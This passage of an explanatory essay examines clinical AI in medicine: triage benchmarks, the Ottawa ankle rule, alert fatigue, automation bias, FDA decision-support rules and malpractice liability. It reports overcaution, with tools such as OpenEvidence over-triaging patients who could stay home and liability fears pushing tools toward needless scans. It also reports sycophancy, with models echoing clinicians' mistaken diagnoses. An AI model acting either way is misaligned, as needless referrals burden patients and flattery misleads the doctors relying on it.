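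Some evidence now supports this worry. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts describing patients and asked how urgently each needed care. In the clear-cut cases, it over-triaged 68.0% of patients who could have stayed at home and under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, had earlier under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies on the same benchmark. Adding objective clinical data to the prompts cut under-triage of emergencies from 25% to zero, but OpenEvidence still over-triaged 57.8% of patients who could have stayed at home.

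Walker's hiking injury, the subject of *Leave Some Stones Unturned* on MDCalc's blog, fits the pattern, because every AI tool advised an X-ray. The Ottawa rules exist because most ankle X-rays find no fracture. Fewer than 15% of emergency patients with ankle injuries have a fracture, yet doctors refer more than 70% for imaging, according to the Society of Radiographers' *The Ottawa guidelines and ankle joints*. A companion rule for midfoot pain adds two tender spots, the navicular bone and the base of the fifth metatarsal. The Ottawa researchers refined the rules on 1,032 adults and tested them on another 453, according to Emory University's *Lit of the Week* (2016). JournalFeed's *Why We Use the Ottawa Ankle Rule* (2017) reports that the rules caught every fracture and could have cut ankle X-rays by 34%.

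Suppose 100 people come in with ankle injuries and 15 have a fracture. With a specificity of 35%, the ankle rule would clear about 30 of the 85 without a fracture and send the other 70 people for X-rays. A tool that recommended an X-ray for everyone would catch the same 15 fractures but require 30 more X-rays. It would also agree with the rule 70% of the time, so a doctor reviewing its advice might not notice that it never clears anyone. X-rays aren't a perfect safeguard either. In the 1995 validation study, according to emDocs, clinicians initially missed fractures on X-rays about as often as the rule missed them.

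Walker could refuse the advice because he is an emergency physician and could examine his own ankle. The story doesn't show that the tools were wrong, since the rule calls for an X-ray in many patients. A better tool would have asked him to press on the bone and try to walk four steps. The tools' agreement is weak evidence that the advice was right, because they all lacked the same information. A doctor who checks one chatbot's advice with another can have the same problem.

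Walker returned to the subject of restraint in *Don't Just Do Something*, published on 31 October 2026. Its epigraph is the emergency physician Jerome Hoffman's pledge to put the patient's interest before his own. The essay then describes a teenage girl who arrives in a neck collar after a minor car crash. She meets all five low-risk criteria of NEXUS, a decision rule for neck injuries, so she doesn't need imaging. Then her father arrives, angry, and soon mentions that he is a lawyer. A doctor in that position already has a selfish reason to order the scan, and an AI note listing a possible fracture would give her another.

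### Too many warnings

The guardian angel would add interruptions to a job that already has too many. *The Future of Clinical Decision Support Is Silence*, Walker's essay of 19 September 2026, begins with "Mary Had a Little Lamb" blaring through an emergency department every 4 to 19 minutes between 2 and 4 a.m. In the subtitle, he complains that "we've been ignoring the lesson for twenty years". In his August essay on the trust layer, Walker wrote that doctors had watched the alerts in electronic health records "become wallpaper". This is usually called alert fatigue, in which people who get too many warnings stop paying attention to them. In some studies, clinicians overrode or ignored as many as 96% of alerts, though they were probably right to do so in many cases.

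The problem is worse because, as Walker says, doctors are usually right. If 10 of every 1,000 discharges are mistakes, and the guardian angel catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 sound decisions, the doctor will get 108 warnings, 99 of them false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any tool that looks for rare mistakes. A developer can reduce the warnings by limiting them to cases where an error is nearly certain or the danger is grave, but the tool will then miss more of the errors Walker wanted it to catch.

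### What doctors do with wrong advice

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Walker described this behavior in the January 2025 interview, when he worried that someone who couldn't tell a sprain from an infected joint "might just listen to the LLM". He didn't use the terms "automation bias" or "overreliance" in that interview or in his two August 2026 essays.

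Experience only partly helps physicians catch AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

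Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on the critical use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, the gap in first-choice accuracy on those cases was about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Every physician had access to AI advice,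 so the trial can't show whether those given bad advice did worse than they would have without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and also tested the kind of checking Walker recommends. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an AI answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

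On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may simply have been harder. The results still suggest that reading the sources, which Walker relies on to expose errors, can sometimes make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

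The physicians in that study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a doctor who opens a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer has none of her own to defend. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually right. With better models, fewer errors would reach her, but she might catch a smaller share of them.

Her skills could also fade if she stops practicing them. In January 2026, Walker discussed this on his podcast, How I Doctor, with Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The show notes to *What Doctors Get Wrong About AI with Robert Wachter, MD* (2026) list the ways AI can improve clinical judgment and "quietly erode core physician skills" at the same time.

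### A model that agrees with the doctor

In July 2026, Walker raised the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. An attending values an intern partly because the intern may disagree with her, which a sycophantic model is less likely to do. In *Who's Responsible When AI Gets It Wrong?*, MDCalc's team summarizes the problem by saying that most models "are trained to be agreeable", which matters more in a high-stakes medical decision than in a productivity tool.

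*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave models a case alone, then with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and then with poor ones, and measured how much of the clinician's input came back in the answer. The models followed both good and bad input. A doctor who types "I think this is a migraine, do you agree?" may therefore get her own mistake back and count it as a second opinion. She can reduce the risk by describing the patient and leaving her diagnosis out. However, when Jia and colleagues put anchoring statements in some of their prompts, OpenEvidence's recommendations did not change significantly.

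### Price's objection

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators and hospitals ask too much of the clinicians who review AI output. Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that physicians are poorly prepared for the job. He told Michigan Law that they often lack the time to double-check, that many trained before anyone taught them to look for algorithmic errors, and that they tend to defer to a machine that has usually been right.

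Some errors are also invisible in any single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognize features of the hospital's physical environment. A doctor reviewing one patient's X-ray would have little chance of discovering that, however careful she was.

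Rejecting an AI tool's advice can also create extra work and legal risk for the physician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and may be liable if the tool was right. An attending who rejects an intern's suggestion about blood cultures doesn't face similar paperwork or liability.

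In *Medicine Was Never Clean*, Walker called fluent errors "the one kind of noise our filters weren't built for". If so, a doctor's signature is weak protection against the errors that worry him most. Yet the essay's subtitle calls clinicians "the right people to judge clinical AI". These claims can both be true if judging means deciding which tools the hospital should use, with test results and time to study them, but they are much harder to reconcile if it means catching each wrong answer during a shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that, although fluent prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

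Walker wants the tool to show how uncertain its output is, while Price would rely less on the person reading it. As long as clinicians are involved, Price wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their role is, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems as if no expert would check their output, and then have specialists audit random samples of their work. Such an audit could have revealed the pneumonia algorithm's flaws.

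Price's other argument is about patients who have no doctor to review AI output. He says a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value in a place without ophthalmologists if one has to check it. Walker's plan doesn't cover those patients. By July 2026, Walker and his podcast guest, the anesthesiologist Sarah Gebauer, agreed that the Physicians' Charter needed an update. One of the reasons listed in the show notes is that some AI tools for patients bypass the physician.

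## Who answers for an AI error, and who should validate the tools?

When a doctor's review misses an AI error, someone else has to deal with it. In August 2026, Walker asked, "if this is wrong, who knows, and who fixes it?" His question covers finding the error and correcting the tool, but an injured patient will also want to know who pays compensation.

Suppose a chatbot applies the Canadian CT Head Rule to a man on a blood thinner, whom the rule doesn't cover, and his doctor sends him home. Two days later he arrives at another hospital with bleeding in his brain. The doctors there may never learn that a chatbot was involved, so nobody will find the error unless someone connects the two visits. The man's family may sue the doctor who sent him home, but correcting the chatbot is the developer's job. A programmer could fix a calculator by adding a question about blood thinners that every later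 user would see. A language model has no equivalent line to edit, so the developer has to change its instructions, sources or training, then test whether the error is gone and whether new ones have appeared.

In his essay on the trust layer, Walker asks for a structure that people can follow, so that when something goes wrong "the error is findable" and can be corrected. He calls liability "murky" and lists it among the reasons that clinical AI stalls, but he doesn't say who should pay. On Dirty White Coat in January 2025, he described himself as "still the one in charge deciding", but a doctor can believe that and still think that the maker of a defective tool should pay for the harm it does.

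### The Physicians' Charter

Walker began working on these questions soon after ChatGPT appeared. He told Memora Health, which sells software for managing patient care, that he had been "obsessed" with the chatbot and was both excited and a little scared. He thought it could help his colleagues but might harm patients. He and people he had met on LinkedIn started a shared Google Doc to describe the future they wanted. Podknife's *Advancing Clinical Workflows With Responsible Healthcare AI* (2024) dates the interview to 27 June 2024.

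In July 2026, MDCalc gave a slightly different history, in which the charter began with a LinkedIn post and Habboushe's worry about what would happen if the technology went "sideways", and MDCalc's team then put the question to a broad group of practicing physicians. The charter sounds like a project among acquaintances in Walker's version and a company initiative in MDCalc's, and it may have been both.

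The charter's ten rules, published in August 2023, are based on the four principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' choices, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Contributors from different specialties wrote the chapters. The charter sets out values and practical guidelines, but it has no legal force, so a vendor can ignore it without penalty.

In mid-2026, Walker revisited the charter on MDCalc's podcast, MDAware, with Sarah Gebauer, one of the charter's main contributors. Gebauer has evaluated AI for the research organization RAND, and Offcall names her as the founder of Validara Health. According to MDCalc's summary in the show notes, parts of the charter had held up well, but others did not account for how fast AI would move. Walker and Gebauer both wanted a new version, which would have to address three developments.

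Companies now link AI agents in chains, where one program's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent might summarize a chart and leave out the blood thinner, another might apply the head rule, and a third might draft the discharge papers. The last two may work perfectly with the information they have. Someone who checks only the discharge papers won't find the first agent's mistake.

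Many companies also build their products on foundation models, large general-purpose models that another firm trained. This makes it harder to establish where the training data came from. A company that doesn't know what the model was trained on will struggle to trace a false statement to its source, let alone remove it.

When patients use AI tools without a doctor, they don't have the person most likely to recognize a medical error. They would have to notice the error themselves and know where to report it.

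Gebauer also said that the definition of de-identified data in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may no longer be adequate, because AI is good at working out who the patients are. She described a tension between protecting patients' privacy and using their data to build accurate, unbiased models. Outside testers would face the same tension, since they need realistic patient records to check a tool.

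The episode is called "Who's Responsible When AI Gets It Wrong?", but MDCalc's summary doesn't report an answer from either doctor.

### Who should test the tools?

Walker has supported regulation in several interviews. According to undated show notes from Healthcare Trailblazers, he wants standardized evaluation tools, regulation and a human in the loop for critical decisions. The notes to Muted in Medicine's *AI in Medicine*, also undated, mention the need for regulation and standards. Both are brief summaries by the podcasts' own writers, and neither specifies what a standard test should measure.

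By August 2026 Walker was more explicit about the limits of regulation, writing that building the trust layer "isn't a job for regulators alone". He added that vendors won't do it voluntarily "once the incentives point elsewhere". He would give the job to people who understand both medicine and software, and admits he is making a case for "physician computer nerds".

The misspelled "liver_diease" in the MedCalc-Bench code shows why he might want such people. A programmer could spot the typo without realizing that it changed a patient's score, and a doctor who noticed the low score might not know where to look in the code. But a physician-programmer who works for a vendor isn't independent of the vendor's incentives, and Walker himself works for a company that sells clinical AI.

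In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) wanted professional organizations to evaluate medical algorithms. A specialty society could employ Walker's physician nerds, test a tool once on behalf of thousands of doctors and publish the result. It would have to work faster than the Swedish study of GPT-4 to publish while its members still used the software it had tested.

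There is a good case for testing tools centrally, because software spreads mistakes widely. Walker made this point about the use of race in clinical equations, often as a stand-in for other factors. "When this gets automated, it scales impact," he said in an undated MDCalc announcement. Yet many tools get little outside scrutiny. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and these are frequently unregulated, as is much of the generative AI in primary care.

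### Which tools does the FDA regulate?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support, meaning tools that give a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

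1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from lab tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results, studies and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

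Walker's ankle shows how the conditions work. The FDA treats any image as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. A product intended to assess injuries from photographs would therefore fail the first condition. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. General chatbots are harder to classify because a product's legal status depends on what it is intended to do.

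The fourth condition overlaps with much of Walker's trust layer. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the tool is for, what information it needs, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include notice of any missing or unexpected patient information.

The agency doesn't think this is enough in an emergency. It says a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. In Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides from an FDA event in March, pairs of similar tools fall on opposite sides of the line:

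| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA oversees the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after trauma |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in the hospital from near-real-time measurements |

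The tools on the left give one specific output instead of a list of options, so strictly speaking they fail the third condition. The FDA has said it will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether a tool qualifies.

The slides' list of devices also includes software that sounds an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. The "guardian angel" that Walker wanted in 2025 would probably count as a device if it warned him that a patient he was discharging might have sepsis.

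Walker wants both transparency and outside testing, but a developer can help its product escape FDA oversight by showing doctors the basis for the product's recommendations, so transparency can end up replacing testing. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to prove that doctors catch the tool's errors. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did not reliably catch errors.

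### When a doctor follows or rejects the advice

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a reasonably competent doctor, and that this caused an injury. Courts mainly judge the care, wherever the idea for it came from.

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg and an AI tool recommends 50 mg. A doctor who gives 50 mg and harms the patient can be sued, and she can't defend herself simply by blaming the software. If she ignores the tool and gives 10 mg, she is usually in a strong legal position, even if this patient would have done better on 50 mg. If the tool recommends the standard 10 mg and she gives 50 mg instead, its advice becomes evidence against her.

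A doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. That protects patients from strange, wrong advice, but it also keeps them from benefiting when the AI correctly suggests something different. Price and colleagues expected liability to change as AI became part of medical practice. Once most competent doctors consult AI, a doctor may have to justify not consulting it.

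Walker's legible uncertainty could also increase a doctor's legal risk. If a tool displays a warning beside a doubtful sentence and the doctor acts on the sentence anyway, the patient's lawyer can show the warning to the jury.

### Should doctors carry the liability?

Shefali Patil, a management researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins think the present arrangement is unfair to doctors. In March 2025, they argued in JAMA Health Forum that people increasingly expect physicians to use AI to minimize errors, while the laws to support them are not in place. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025) describes the result as a "no-win" scenario, in which doctors rely on opaque tools but bear full accountability for what happens. Patil and her colleagues warn that this could worsen both burnout and the errors that AI is supposed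 to prevent. They also predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, according to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*

Walker's transparency requirements would make the tools less opaque, but would leave the rest of the "no-win" scenario in place.

Doctors' organizations share the concern. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians warns in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026) that its members risk sole legal liability if AI harms a patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) said in November 2023 that physicians' liability for using AI should be limited, according to HIT Consultant. In its 2026 framework, the AMA also says that physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions. Limiting liability is compatible with that responsibility if the limit applies to defects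 that a doctor couldn't reasonably have found, but it is harder to defend if it also covers doctors who didn't look for any.

One compromise is to share liability. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that participants at a medical AI conference recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for care, but that technology companies accept part of the liability if health systems adopt their tools widely. They also wanted companies to take some responsibility when patients use AI directly.

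There is a strong case for holding hospitals partly responsible as well. They choose the tool, decide where staff will use it and can compare results across thousands of patients. That makes them better placed than any one doctor to find a flaw like the one in Price's pneumonia algorithm.

Walker's own argument gives him a reason to favor holding developers liable. If vendors stop investing in safety when their incentives change, liability is one way to keep them investing, because a developer has more financial reason to find and fix errors when it pays for the resulting injuries than when doctors do. But too much liability could make the tools overcautious. A developer worried about lawsuits might make its tool recommend a scan or an emergency visit whenever there was any doubt, and in tests OpenEvidence already recommends urgent care for too many patients.

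### What if AI works without a doctor?

All these proposals assume that a doctor makes the final decision. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues challenged that assumption in their August 2026 JAMA paper, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel is a former White House health policy adviser, and his co-authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla.

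They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose skills. Their most controversial claim is that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having a doctor correct it will probably make care worse, because the doctor will overrule good advice more often than catch bad advice. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

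If they are right, the click on "sign" that Walker described as a safeguard would make patients less safe and would mainly serve to give them someone to sue. The experiment in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could consult it supports their view, though it was very small. Sumant Ranji, a physician who urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points to medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. Researchers in that field traditionally distinguish between the structure of care, its processes and its outcomes. Choosing the recommended test is a process, and patients who receive every recommended test don't necessarily live longer.

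John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded more bluntly, telling Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right about what patients prefer today, but that doesn't answer a claim about which kind of care works better.

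Vinod Khosla also has money at stake. He disclosed in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that he has invested in a primary-care start-up his son co-founded. Doctors there supervise AI assistants, the model he now expects autonomous AI to outperform.

The physician Lukasz Kowalczyk replied on MDCalc's blog on 11 October 2026. He called the JAMA article "a serious argument" but said it skipped the harder question of what replacing a physician means. He objected that companies can't claim the savings from replacing doctors while leaving the cost of doctors' liability to someone else.

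To use invented numbers, suppose an autonomous service handles a million visits and seriously injures 20 patients, and each claim costs $500,000. The claims total $10 million, or $10 a visit. A company charging $5 a visit would look much cheaper than a doctor, but only if it didn't have to pay those claims.

Kowalczyk's point is compatible with the prediction that AI will give better care. If autonomous AI injured fewer patients than doctors do, its maker could buy insurance, include the premium in the price and perhaps still charge less. A company's willingness to do that would be useful evidence that it trusted its product.

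The law isn't ready for such a service. In Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?*, Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says there is no legal framework for suing a machine. According to epocrates, insurers also have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulations are written on the assumption that a human is supervising. Emanuel accepts that these problems need work. He told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays discussion of how to use and pay for it.

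In another JAMA article, Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI under a system similar to the one for doctors, Axios reported. Wachter thinks that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He and Emanuel disagree about how good the technology will be, but both support licensing. A licensing board could test a tool before patients used it, investigate complaints and suspend the tool if its developer didn't correct an error. That would largely answer Walker's question, even for patients who have no doctor. Compensation would need a separate rule, such as requiring developers to carry malpractice insurance as a condition of the license.
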